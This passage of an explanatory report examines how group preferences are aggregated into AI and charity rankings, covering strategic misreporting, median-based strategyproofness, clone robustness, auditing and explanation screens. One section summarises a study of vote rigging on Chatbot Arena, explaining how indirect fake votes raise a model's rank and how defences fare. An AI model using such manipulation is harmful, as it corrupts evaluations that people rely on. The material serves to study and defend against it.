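4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and record each organisation's position.

The charity can then report how often each organisation reached the top twelve and the range of positions it held in 90% of the runs. Chatbot Arena similarly places one model below another only when their bootstrap intervals do not overlap, so models that the data cannot separate may share a rank. This is more cautious than listing them by score, but Huang and colleagues could still change which models ranked first by removing 29 of the 57,477 votes.

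The size of the winner's lead is a poor substitute for such a test. Boehmer and colleagues treated each Formula 1 season as an election in which every race ranks the drivers. The 2008 champion won by one point but remained the most likely winner even after many random swaps between neighbouring drivers. The 1988 champion won by three points, but a small amount of noise made another driver more likely to win.

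With short questionnaires, the bootstrap fit needs a penalty on large weights because a new set can contain only one kind of choice. For the contributor with ten answers, about 11% of the new sets would contain only choices of the nearer organisation. The designers also have to decide whether to redraw the contributors as well as their judgements. Redrawing only the judgements keeps the panel fixed and measures the uncertainty about its members' preferences. Redrawing the contributors too, within each group, gives a rough idea of how the ranking might change with a different panel, but three employees are too few for a reliable estimate.

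Resampling cannot reveal an error that is present in every run, such as a missing feature. The designers should therefore refit the models with different features, or with curves instead of straight lines. In Pittsburgh, they could also replace each person's learned model with the scoring rule that person wrote. An organisation that stays in the top twelve under all these changes has a strong claim to the donation. If two organisations keep changing places, the charity could treat them as tied and send the food to the one that has waited longer.

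## Contributors who answer strategically or maliciously

The errors considered so far are honest, but people may also manipulate the result on purpose, in at least three ways. A real contributor may exaggerate to get a better result. Someone may open many accounts and vote with all of them. An organiser may choose the alternatives or the questions so that a favourite does well. Checking identities keeps out fake accounts, but it doesn't stop a real contributor from exaggerating or an organiser from padding the list of alternatives.

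### Burying a rival

In the profile of five contributors, the Borda count puts *b* first with 7 points to 6 for *a*, although three of the five like *a* best. Suppose two of those three submit the ranking *a*, *c*, *b* when their true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*. They give *a* as many points as before, but *b* gets nothing from them. The totals become 6 for *a*, 5 for *b* and 4 for *c*, so *a* wins. If only one of them had lied, *a* and *b* would have tied.

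The two people who prefer *b* already rank *a* last, so they can't take any more points from it. But they like *c* better than *a*, so they could respond by putting *c* first. If they do, and the other three all bury *b*, *c* wins with 7 points to 6 for *a* and 2 for *b*, even though all five contributors think *c* is worse than *b*.

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more alternatives, any strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter always gets their first choice (as stated in Liu and Moitra, *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, 2021). The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, and assumes that voters may hold any ranking.

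The theorem guarantees that a voter can gain by lying in some profile, but not that such profiles are common or that a voter can recognise one. The two people who buried *b* had to know that *b* was the main rival. A rule can be strategyproof when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Majority voting is strategyproof with only two alternatives, and other rules can be too if they use chance or if people's preferences have a limited form.

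### Lying to a fitted model

Contributors to a virtual democracy answer comparisons before anyone knows which donations will arrive, so they can't submit a false ranking for one donation. A contributor who wants to manipulate the result has to distort the weights in their model, which affects every later decision.

The volunteer driver wanted the pantry to win, but the Borda count chose the shelter. If the driver had ranked the pantry first, the programme second and the shelter last, all three organisations would have tied on 3 points. But with only driving time and poverty as features, a linear model ranks the shelter last only if it scores long drives and low poverty as advantages. To produce that model, the driver would have to answer many of the questions backwards, and the model would then favour longer drives for later donations. More features would allow subtler lies, because the driver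 might find one that counts against the shelter but rarely affects other decisions.

General exaggeration is easier. The driver thinks one minute is worth two percentage points of poverty, but could answer as if it were worth five. Nearby organisations would then get more of the driver's points. The model would also cast some votes the driver disagrees with, such as choosing an organisation one minute nearer over one with a poverty rate four percentage points higher.

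The risk is greater if the designers average the weights, because a contributor can then gain influence by hiding their doubts about close pairs, without misstating any trade-off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in pooled models, whose training contributors can manipulate when honest answers are noisy. Someone with a slight preference might honestly choose the answer they prefer 60% of the time, but can have more effect by choosing it every time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that a pooled model's implicit Borda count gives people a reason to misreport, and concludes that collecting the data is itself a problem of designing incentives.

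### How much one liar can change

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people lie to a system that tries to maximise average satisfaction. Each of *k* people answers a fixed set of *n* comparisons, and each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of *d* features. A liar answers as if they had different weights.

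One of their examples can be restated in terms of food donations. One contributor cares only about short drives, and another cares only about need. A balanced policy scores 0.5 on both, while a convenient policy scores 0.75 on short drives and 0 on need. With honest answers, the system chooses the balanced policy, which gives each person 0.5. But if the first contributor pretends to dislike sending food to needy areas, their false weight of −1 on need cancels the other person's weight of 1, and the system switches to the convenient policy. The first contributor then gets 0.75 and the other gets nothing.

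Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, that person pretends to care about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing lies completely can also greatly reduce satisfaction. In the worst case, no strategyproof method can achieve more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, even with unlimited data, which is about 4% with 23 contributors. The proof treats the learning method as a voting rule and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that allows for chance. Under that theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person can go against everyone else's wishes, and choosing between two options fails when nobody likes either.

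### Why medians resist exaggeration

Suppose three contributors have weights of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 per minute of driving. Both the mean and the median are −0.2. If the third person exaggerates and reports −3, the mean moves to −1.1, but the median stays at −0.2. That person can move the median only by claiming to mind driving less than the middle person does, which moves it further from their true weight. So nobody gains by lying when the median is used, as long as each person has an ideal weight and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal.

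When there are several features, designers can take the median of each one separately. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) explains that this remains strategyproof when people want the result to be as close as possible to their ideal point. With two features and an odd number of people, no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike comes closer to the best possible result in the worst case.

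But the combined medians may not represent anyone's preferences. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three people with weights of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median weight for every feature is 0, so a model using the medians would give all organisations the same score, although each person cares strongly about one feature. The rule also doesn't stop groups from gaining by misreporting together. If all three people agreed to report a weight of 1/3 for every feature, the result would be closer to each person's true weights than (0, 0, 0) is.

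A more serious problem for a charity is that contributors care about the weights only because they affect where the food goes. In a hypothetical example, organisation *x* is one unit closer than *y*, but *y* is one unit needier.

| | Weight on closeness | Weight on need | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 6 | 5 | *x* |
| Volunteer | 1 | 2 | *y* |
| Manager | 3 | 4 | *y* |
| Median, honest answers | 3 | 4 | *y* |
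| Median if the donor claims not to care about need | 3 | 2 | *x* |

The donor can't raise the median weight on closeness but can lower the median weight on need, so a single lie about need overrules the other two contributors. Medians are also insensitive to strong minority preferences for the same reason that they are insensitive to exaggeration, so using them would not protect the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

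### A median with a guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and finds a range of weights consistent with them. For every combination of people's weights within those ranges, it takes the median weight on each feature. It then scores each possible policy by the medians least favorable to it and chooses the policy with the highest score.

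Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the most that a person can gain by lying is

κ√(*d*/*n*)

where κ is larger when that person's questions cover the possible policies poorly. The designers fix the questions in advance, so a contributor can't change κ by answering differently. Four times as many answers would halve the limit.

The method accepts some loss of quality in return. If everyone answers honestly, the shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly

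√(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*)

where κ\* measures how well the questions cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median in place of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second term grows with the number of people, so doubling the contributors means that each must answer four times as many questions to keep it the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not give the constants, so a charity could not use these formulas to work out how many questions to ask.

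These guarantees don't contradict the 1/*k* limit, because they rest on an extra assumption and allow a small gain from lying. They require that the system can adjust each feature independently, so that the achievable combinations form a box. The best policy in a box pushes each feature as far as possible in whichever direction the median weight points. Exaggerating the size of a weight then achieves nothing, and the donor's trick in the table would fail because the median weight on need stays positive. The options for food donations don't form a box, because the nearest organisation is often not the neediest and a dispatcher has to trade proximity against need.

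### Counting sides, or drawing lots

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the size of people's weights. For each decision between two options, their method counts only which option each contributor prefers. If preferences are linear in the features, any voting rule in which gaining a supporter never hurts an option is then strategyproof. A contributor who lies can change only their own votes, and each false vote can only help the option they like less.

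The guarantee covers only decisions between two options, but a food donation may have hundreds of possible recipients. A random dictatorship can handle longer lists. For each decision, it picks one contributor at random, with probabilities the designers fix in advance, and follows that person's model. With the five contributors, *a* would get the food 60% of the time and *b* 40%. A contributor who lies can only make their own model choose worse when it is picked.

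Ordinary pooled training gives the same results on average as a random dictatorship in one special case. People must answer with perfect consistency, each person must supply an equal share of the answers to every question, and the training questions must match the decisions the system will face. The system must also choose between two options at random according to its predicted probabilities. A system that always picks the highest-scoring alternative still gives contributors the same incentives as a Borda count.

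In the worst case, when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly disagrees, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on answers from the Pittsburgh food project, a kidney study, the Moral Machine and Community Alignment, and in each it lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In the food and kidney data, people disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which way they should count. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. On Community Alignment, however, some people did worse than if the system had chosen at random, under both random dictatorship and ordinary pooled training.

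Designers can also pay people to be honest. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends a payment scheme from auction theory to pairwise answers about how to share resources. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's weight over time, so that honest answers earn more influence or money in the long run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that work without a known correct answer, including some that reward people for agreeing with each other. Rewarding agreement would suit moral questions poorly, because a person with an unusual view would earn more by hiding it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

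### Padding the list

An organiser can exploit the Borda count's sensitivity to which options are listed without changing anyone's answers. If the organiser adds a near-copy of *c* to the five-contributor profile and everyone ranks it just below *c*, *b* has 12 points and *a* has 9, so *b*'s lead grows from one point to three.

Duplicates can also appear by accident when language models write the alternatives. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. They prove that the standard pooled model fails this test, even when the data match the population's preferences perfectly.

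Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so unusual answers get more weight. In their example, the possible answers fill a square, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to one of these corners splits most of that corner's weight between the two. These two answers have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights change only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a model fitted with these weights is robust to approximate clones if people give similar answers similar scores.

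A weighted Borda count shows why this works. If *c* and its copy each count as half an alternative, the scores return to 7 for *b* and 6 for *a*. The weights don't settle whether *c* should affect the order of *a* and *b* at all.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the remedy on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. The standard model gave romance the highest average score in the original data, but art came first after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. This is one example with simulated judges, and the researchers say it does not show how often duplicates cause trouble.

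The remedy also requires someone to decide which options count as similar. Two pantries on the same street may have nearly identical features and still serve different people. An organiser who can no longer pad the list might choose features that make the options favoured by a rival's supporters look like duplicates, or leave a feature out of the questions so that no model can learn a weight for it.

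### Fake accounts on a public leaderboard

Open websites can't know how many of their voters are separate people. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how easily someone could exploit this. To avoid affecting the real ranking, they added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 language models. The study shows a weakness but is not evidence that anyone had exploited it.

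Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two language models until the visitor has voted, so a cheat has to recognise them from their answers. Voting only for a favourite is inefficient, because any one model appears in about 1% of comparisons. Earlier research found that gaining a single place took more than 10,000 interactions. But the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the favourite's position. By using these votes too, Min and colleagues could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. With 20,000 false votes, models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when voting only for the favourite.

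The defences tested helped only partly. Suspending accounts that repeated the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but a cheat could avoid suspension by varying the votes. Discarding results that looked unlikely given past scores cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting. This filter also discards honest but unexpected answers, which in a vote about preferences may come from people in a minority.

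### How much corruption a ranking can survive

Whatever the method, fake votes making up 10% of the votes between two organisations can reverse any majority smaller than about 55.6% among the honest votes. No method can detect this from the totals alone, because a different group of voters, all honest, could have produced the same totals.

Liu and Moitra ask how well a method can recover a whole ranking when an attacker controls fewer than 10% of the votes. The attacker sees every honest ranking before choosing the false ones. The honest rankings follow a Mallows model, so they all vary around one central ranking. Maximum likelihood can fail badly here because of a single false ranking. Liu and Moitra's method repeatedly improves its estimate of each alternative's position and of how the positions vary together, which helps it to limit the effect of suspicious votes. If a share ε of the votes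 is false, the error in the estimated positions is at most a constant times

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ)

where φ is again the amount of noise. To measure the error, they square the number of places by which each alternative is wrong, add up the squares and take the square root. The limit does not grow with the number of alternatives, and it is close to the best that any method can achieve.

The number of voters required grows with the number of alternatives. The proof requires about (*m*/ε)² rankings of *m* alternatives, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. With 5% false votes (ε = 0.05), that is at least 57,600 rankings for 12 organisations and nearly 58 million for 380, before the logarithmic factor. Smaller groups of voters might still do well, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

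The assumption of a central ranking is also questionable when a charity's contributors sincerely disagree. If 8% of them share an unusual view, the method may treat their rankings much like a coordinated attack. In Pittsburgh, one employee's model had 15 of the 100 votes, so a single dishonest employee would have exceeded the 10% limit.

### What the defences cost

Fake accounts were a small risk in the Pittsburgh project because the charity invited people it knew, but this also meant that the charity controlled who heard about the project. An open system would need to check identities, which could discourage people who rely on donated food and don't want to be on a list. A shelter could give its clients single-use codes so that they could take part without giving the charity their names, but the charity would have to trust the shelter not to use the codes itself. Limiting votes from each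 internet connection is less intrusive, but it would shut out people who share a connection at a shelter or library.

Caps on influence limit the damage when checks fail. Pittsburgh gave all donors together 11 of the 100 votes. Six fake donors added to the six real ones would have taken half of these, or 5.5 votes. If all models had counted equally, the fakes would have had about 21% of the votes. But a cap on each group works only if the organisers can tell who belongs to it, and it doesn't reduce the influence of an insider whose group has many votes and few members.

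Choosing questions at random prevents an organiser from concentrating on pairs that favour one result, if people can verify that the draw was random. It also prevents contributors from steering an active-learning system towards the questions where lying helps most. However, people may have to answer more questions, which is a burden for volunteers.

Screening out unreliable people is common in commercial data collection. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts and test questions are impractical with anonymous users, and instead uses differences in quality between language models to decide how much weight to give each user's answers. Any such screen can change the result. In tests reported by *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings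 by more than 13 points out of 100. Consistency is also a poor test of honesty, because a liar who follows a false rule may answer more consistently than someone thinking hard about each case.

A small charity could learn more by leaving out each contributor in turn and ranking the organisations again. If leaving out one person often changes which organisation comes first, that person's answers most deserve a follow-up conversation, though this doesn't prove that the person lied.

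## What an outsider can check

The charity has everyone's fitted models, so it can rerun its ranking with any one contributor left out. But an organisation that received no food would have to take the charity's word for the result. A ranking is auditable if someone who doesn't trust the operator can check specific claims about how it was made, such as "we used the Borda count" or "no donor had more than two votes".

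Transparency means that information is available, and an explanation is an account of a result that people can follow. A system can offer both and still not be auditable. For example, a charity might publish its code but not the contributors' answers, or give a clear reason for a decision when the real reason was different.

In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) call a decision transparent to a person if that person has enough information to tell whether it meets their own standard. Someone who only wants the food to reach a poor area needs to see where it went. Someone who insists on the Borda count needs to know which rule was used, and a single result can't show that. In the invented example with the driver, caseworker and dispatcher, the shelter wins under both Borda and Copeland. A charity that used Copeland could claim to have used Borda, and nobody could tell from that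 donation that the claim was false. An outsider would need the code, or enough past decisions to find one where the two rules give different winners.

### Four tests and the records they need

An outsider who wants to recompute a ranking can start from the contributors' answers or from the fitted weights. Starting from the weights is easier, but it would not reveal whether an operator had dropped inconvenient answers before fitting the models.

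Auditors should also be able to trace a result to the people, groups and features that produced it. Contributors should be able to check the model that votes for them and correct it if it is wrong. Anyone affected by a result should be able to contest it, whether or not they contributed. An organisation might dispute a fact, such as its number of clients, or a step, such as its removal from the list because it was thought to have closed. Good records can settle both kinds of dispute. If the organisation objects to the contributors' values, it needs someone with the authority to reopen the question.

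| Record | Linear models with Borda | Averaged model | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions shown | Features of both alternatives | Features of both alternatives | Full prompts and answers |
| Answers | Each contributor's choices | Each contributor's choices | Each choice, with a code for the person who made it |
| Exclusions | Dropped people and answers; organisations removed before ranking | Dropped people and answers | Dropped people, prompts and answers |
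| Fitted weights | One set per contributor | Every individual set and the mean | All the network's parameters |
| Voting weights | Votes per group and per person | Any rescaling before averaging | Each person's share of the training judgements |
| Code version | Fitting and counting | Fitting and averaging | Training code, settings, starting model and random seeds |
| Human overrides | The dispatcher's choices and reasons | Any rules that overrule the model | Any manual changes to the scores |

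A food charity must also save the organisations' features as they were at the time of each decision, because someone who recomputed June's ranking from July's data could get a different result.

### Dividing a Borda total among the contributors

A Borda total splits exactly into one part for each person. If contributor *i* has *vᵢ* votes and ranks alternative *x* in place *rᵢ(x)* out of *m*, then

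total for *x* = Σ *vᵢ* × (*m* − *rᵢ(x)*)

In the profile of five contributors, three rank the organisations *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The total for *b* is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the total for *a* is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6. Each of the two contributors who rank *b* first adds 2 to its lead over *a*, and each of the other three subtracts 1.

Removing a person changes the winner if the winner's lead over some rival is smaller than the amount that person adds to it. Here *b* leads *a* by 1 point, so removing either of the two people who rank *b* first gives the food to *a*, by 6 points to 5. The check has to cover every rival, because the new winner may not be the original runner-up. With 23 contributors and 380 organisations, that takes fewer than 9,000 subtractions.

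The calculation needs more care if removing a person changes other people's votes or models. The Pittsburgh system fixes each group's total votes, so removing one of the three employees would give the other two 23 votes each instead of 15.3. In a hierarchical model, one person's answers affect everyone's weights, so the designers would have to refit all the models.

Other kinds of election may have no unique way to divide the influence. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) explains the result of a committee election by giving each voter an imaginary budget to spend on the winners. Many sets of payments usually fit the same result, so the paper proposes sanity checks, for example that voters in identical positions should have equal budgets.

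A feature's effect on a Borda total is harder to trace than a person's. The driver's score for the pantry is 5 higher than for the shelter, because the shorter drive adds 20 and the lower poverty rate subtracts 15. But the driver's ranking would be the same if the gap were only 0.1, so these amounts are not shares of the Borda points. An auditor can instead measure a feature's effect by changing it and recounting. If the shelter were five minutes away instead of fifteen, all three contributors would rank it first, and its Borda total would rise from 4 to 6.

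### Averaged and neural models

In an averaged model, the score gap between two options can be divided exactly by person and by feature. In the earlier example, the contributor who strongly prefers *x* adds 4 to the gap (5 for size and −1 for poverty), and the two who prefer *y* add −1 each. This breakdown is more complete than Borda allows, but it requires the individual weights. An outsider who has only the mean weights can't tell whether they reflect broad agreement or one person's large weights.

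| Test | Linear models with Borda | Averaged model | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the ranking | Straightforward | Straightforward | Requires retraining, which may not give identical scores |
| Trace a result | Exact for people; by experiment for features | Exact for both | Retraining or estimates |
| Verify and correct one's own model | Possible | Possible, but with little effect in a large group | Usually no individual model to inspect |
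| Contest a result | Facts and steps are checkable | Facts and steps are checkable | Bad answers are easy to show, but their causes are not |

These are the best cases, where the operator has kept every record and is willing to share it. Even then, a Moral Machine visitor who corrected one of their weights by 1 would change the average across 1.3 million people by less than one millionth.

Outsiders can test a neural system's behaviour without understanding its parameters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a whole AI system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes, and proposes checking it against the axioms of voting theory. For example, the system should not choose an outcome if everyone likes some alternative at least as much and someone prefers that alternative. The paper also suggests measuring how far a system satisfies each axiom,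 since few systems would satisfy one perfectly. Such tests could take a lot of computation for a reward model, because testing different preferences means changing the training data and retraining the model.

An outsider could more easily check how often a neural network agrees with a known voting rule, but high agreement can be misleading. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) found that networks could be highly accurate and still often violate the core axioms. Training them on data chosen to illustrate an axiom didn't make them follow it better.

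### The explanation screen in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues built a screen that lists the twelve top-ranked organisations. For each one, it highlights any feature on which the organisation is in the top 10% of recipients, such as those with the highest poverty rates. It shows the organisation's Borda score next to the maximum, which it would get if every model ranked it first. It also gives the average rank from each group: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors.

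The highlighting doesn't show why an organisation ranked highly, although the paper's caption says the highlighted features led to its selection. A very high poverty rate would appear in yellow even if poverty had no effect on any model's scores. A short drive could determine the result without being highlighted if enough other organisations were even closer.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the Borda score can indicate consensus. A score near the maximum does, but a middling score can reflect either agreement or division. An organisation that everyone ranks halfway down the list gets about the same score as one that half the voters rank first and the other half rank last.

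The group averages allow a partial audit. If they are plain averages of the members' ranks, they determine the Borda total, because members of a group have equal votes. Suppose 200 organisations are available, and one has average ranks of 5 among staff, 20 among recipient organisations, 10 among volunteers and 30 among donors. Its total is

46 × 195 + 24 × 180 + 19 × 190 + 11 × 170 = 18,770

or 94% of the maximum of 19,900. Someone who knew the group votes could therefore check the addition. They could not check whether the ranks themselves were right, or whether a group's average concealed sharp disagreement among its members.

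Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often included none of these choices. Four liked being able to see opinions that might differ from the dispatchers'. One employee said she might use the group rankings to break ties. Almost everyone was glad that a dispatcher still made the final decision, because a person might know useful details. The same employee gave the example of someone at one organisation who "loves peaches" and bakes pies with them. An outsider can tell this kind of knowledge from favouritism only if the dispatcher records the reason for each choice.

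One volunteer (V6 in the study) lost some trust in the charity after graphs of the groups' average models showed her that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because many people had helped to build it, and she was pleased that the screen would show staff how their views differed from the volunteers'. She had learned something true, so her loss of trust does not mean the explanation failed. However, she had no way to judge whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had. One donor trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers, but people who have never met them cannot trust it for that reason.

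A rejected organisation could not learn from the screen why it had missed the top twelve, or whether the system had removed it before the vote. The screen also didn't show how accurate the models were, or that eight of them belonged to people who had left the study early. The main text of the paper mentions no release of the answers, weights or code, so a reader could not recompute any of the rankings.

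### Giving reasons for a voting result

A correct count doesn't explain why the winner deserved to win. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Voting*, point out that people can use a record of an algorithm's steps to verify the count, but are unlikely to gain much confidence in the decision from it. They instead derive the Borda winner from simple principles. For the five contributors, such an explanation could go like this:

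1. Two people with exactly opposite rankings cancel out, so adding them should not change the winner. Add two people who rank the organisations *c*, *a*, *b* and two who rank them *b*, *a*, *c*.
2. The nine rankings now contain two complete cycles, each made up of *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. A cycle treats all three organisations alike, so remove both.
3. One *a*, *b*, *c* ranking and two *b*, *a*, *c* rankings remain. Everyone puts *c* last and two of the three people prefer *b* to *a*, so *b* should win.

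Someone who thinks *a* should win can reject the second step, just as they would reject Saari's argument that cycles cancel out. The explanation makes clear which principle the two sides disagree about, but it does not settle the dispute.

Boixel and Endriss (2020) say in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* that a justification has an explanatory and a normative part. Its steps must lead to the result, and its principles must be acceptable to people. The reviewers of *Explainable Voting* debated at length how appealing such principles are, according to NeurIPS's 2020 review summary.

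Peters and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to explain a Borda result grows with the square of the number of alternatives, and that almost every profile needs about that many. The number of voters matters much less: their explanation for a mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for eight voters. The method could therefore produce a readable explanation for a choice among a few organisations, but not among 380. It also takes the rankings as given, so an explanation can be perfect even if the models that produced the rankings fit badly.

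A rejected organisation may care more about why it lost. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) notes that "why not *a*?" questions are closely related to research on bribery, the problem of finding which ballots someone would have to change to get a different winner. In the example, *a* would have tied with *b* if one of the two people who ranked *a* last had ranked it second.

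Tailoring explanations to each person can lead to deception. Abramowitz and Mattei describe how an operator could tell one person that a decision followed one rule and tell another that it followed a different rule, when at most one of these statements is true. The two people might discover this only by comparing what they were told.

### Losers' consent

Losers' consent is political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a visual display of other people's views and experiences could strengthen it. The researchers asked 181 online workers in the United States to vote on a $30 minimum wage, on using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and on giving strong priority to domestic job applicants.

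There were four groups of 42 to 48 participants. Two groups first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. One of these groups, and one of the two that were not interviewed, also saw the display. The display arranged interviewees by their support for the proposal, as predicted by a language model from their interviews, and viewers could listen to recorded excerpts. Interviewees could correct the prediction about them. All participants then saw a simulated decision that went against their own view.

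| Outcome | Effect of the display on people without an interview (standard deviations) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The display increased trust without changing people's minds about the policies. Its effect on trust was only about 0.18 for people who had given an interview, 0.53 smaller than for those who had not. The interviewees are the participants most like contributors to a virtual democracy. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. However, the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, so the two groups may have differed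 in other ways.

The experiment also shows that an explanation can increase people's trust in a result they cannot check. The researchers chose which interviewees to display to match a predetermined result, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that leaned against it. This put everyone in the same situation, but it also meant that the display raised trust in a tally arranged in advance. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, then felt reassured on hearing their own recording, which was genuine but was not evidence that the sample was fair.

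In follow-up interviews, several people asked for information that would have helped them check the process, such as who had voted each way and how the researchers had built the AI system. Another wanted a trusted body to approve it. One person rejected majority support as a reason for a decision because it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business.

### Dividing money with Deep Funding

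Deep Funding uses experts' comparisons to divide money among open-source software projects. A juror might judge whether one contributor deserves twice as much credit as another for a piece of software. Machine-learning models then extend these judgements to more than 40,000 links between projects in the Ethereum ecosystem. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in the scheme, praises the idea but criticises its pilot.

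After a year, the pilot had only about 600 data points. For 64.5% of the comparisons, just one juror had answered, so nobody can tell whether other jurors would have agreed. The essay gives a margin of error of about ±11% and argues that such noisy data can't show which model is best. It also reports that participants could not trace why a project had received a particular amount.

By this account, Deep Funding fails the tracing test, but an outsider might still be able to recompute the payments. They would need the jurors' answers, the exclusions, the code and parameters of the chosen model, the rule for choosing it, and any later adjustments. The essay's case study does not specify which of these are public. Even with all of them, reproducing every payment would confirm only that the organisers had run the model they described. To check whether the model captured the experts' views, an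 outsider would have to collect more judgements and compare them with its predictions.

### The costs of disclosure

Publishing every record would make a ranking easier to audit but could expose the contributors. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) reviews methods for justifying voting results, and these methods reveal all the ballots. Removing names may not protect contributors in a small charity. Lee and colleagues withheld personal details about the three employees, but an employee who knew the staff's average weights could use their own to work out the average of the other two.

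Choosing the winner partly by chance can limit what a result reveals about any one person. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) studies a version of the Borda count in which alternatives with higher scores are more likely to win. At one setting, an alternative's chance of winning is proportional to *e*^(score/(2*m* − 2)). With the five contributors, *b* would win 48% of the time, *a* 38% and *c* 14%, although all five prefer *b* to *c*. An auditor would also need evidence that the operator had not repeated the draw until a favourite won.

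A small charity could instead show all the records to an independent auditor who must keep them confidential. It could also give each contributor a copy of their own answers, their fitted model and the rankings it produced for the count. The auditor would check the whole count, and contributors could spot errors in their own models. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer rely on the charity alone.

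Disclosure can also help people manipulate the system. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think contributors could hardly ever benefit, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. Publishing the exact weights would make those decisions easier to predict. Releasing the weights only after contributors have finished answering would reduce the risk from contributors, but recipient organisations could still misreport their number of clients if they knew which numbers scored best.

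A clear explanation can also make an unfair choice of participants look legitimate. Lee and colleagues intended the group rankings partly as a reminder that the algorithm represented all the stakeholder groups. But clients of the recipient organisations had no part in building the models or voting, although the researchers had interviewed clients for the earlier study that supplied the features. A dispatcher who saw four groups' opinions beside every recommendation might assume that everyone affected had a vote. The screen could correct that impression by showing who had contributed a model, how many votes each group had, and that the clients who would eat the food had no vote.

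## Whose preferences the ranking represents

The clients of Pittsburgh's pantries and shelters had no vote because the researchers chose the participants before anyone judged a pair of organisations, and no later step could change that. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) divides such early decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers find out those views) and aggregation (how they combine them). Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the group, because somebody first has to decide who belongs to it. For example, women in the United States and other countries got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

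Baum's main example is a driverless car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or more slowly, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. Mersky and Samaras found that the per-mile energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on their programming. If the car learns its habits from whoever sets the driving mode, only the occupants' preferences count.

How preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences count. Suppose one occupant of the car is an environmentalist who drives fast. The car would speed up if it followed a record of her driving, but slow down if it followed her answers to a questionnaire about how people ought to drive. Baum thinks one could argue that either measure captures her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, at which the future matters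 more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Much of this spread appears to come from differences in the researchers' procedures.

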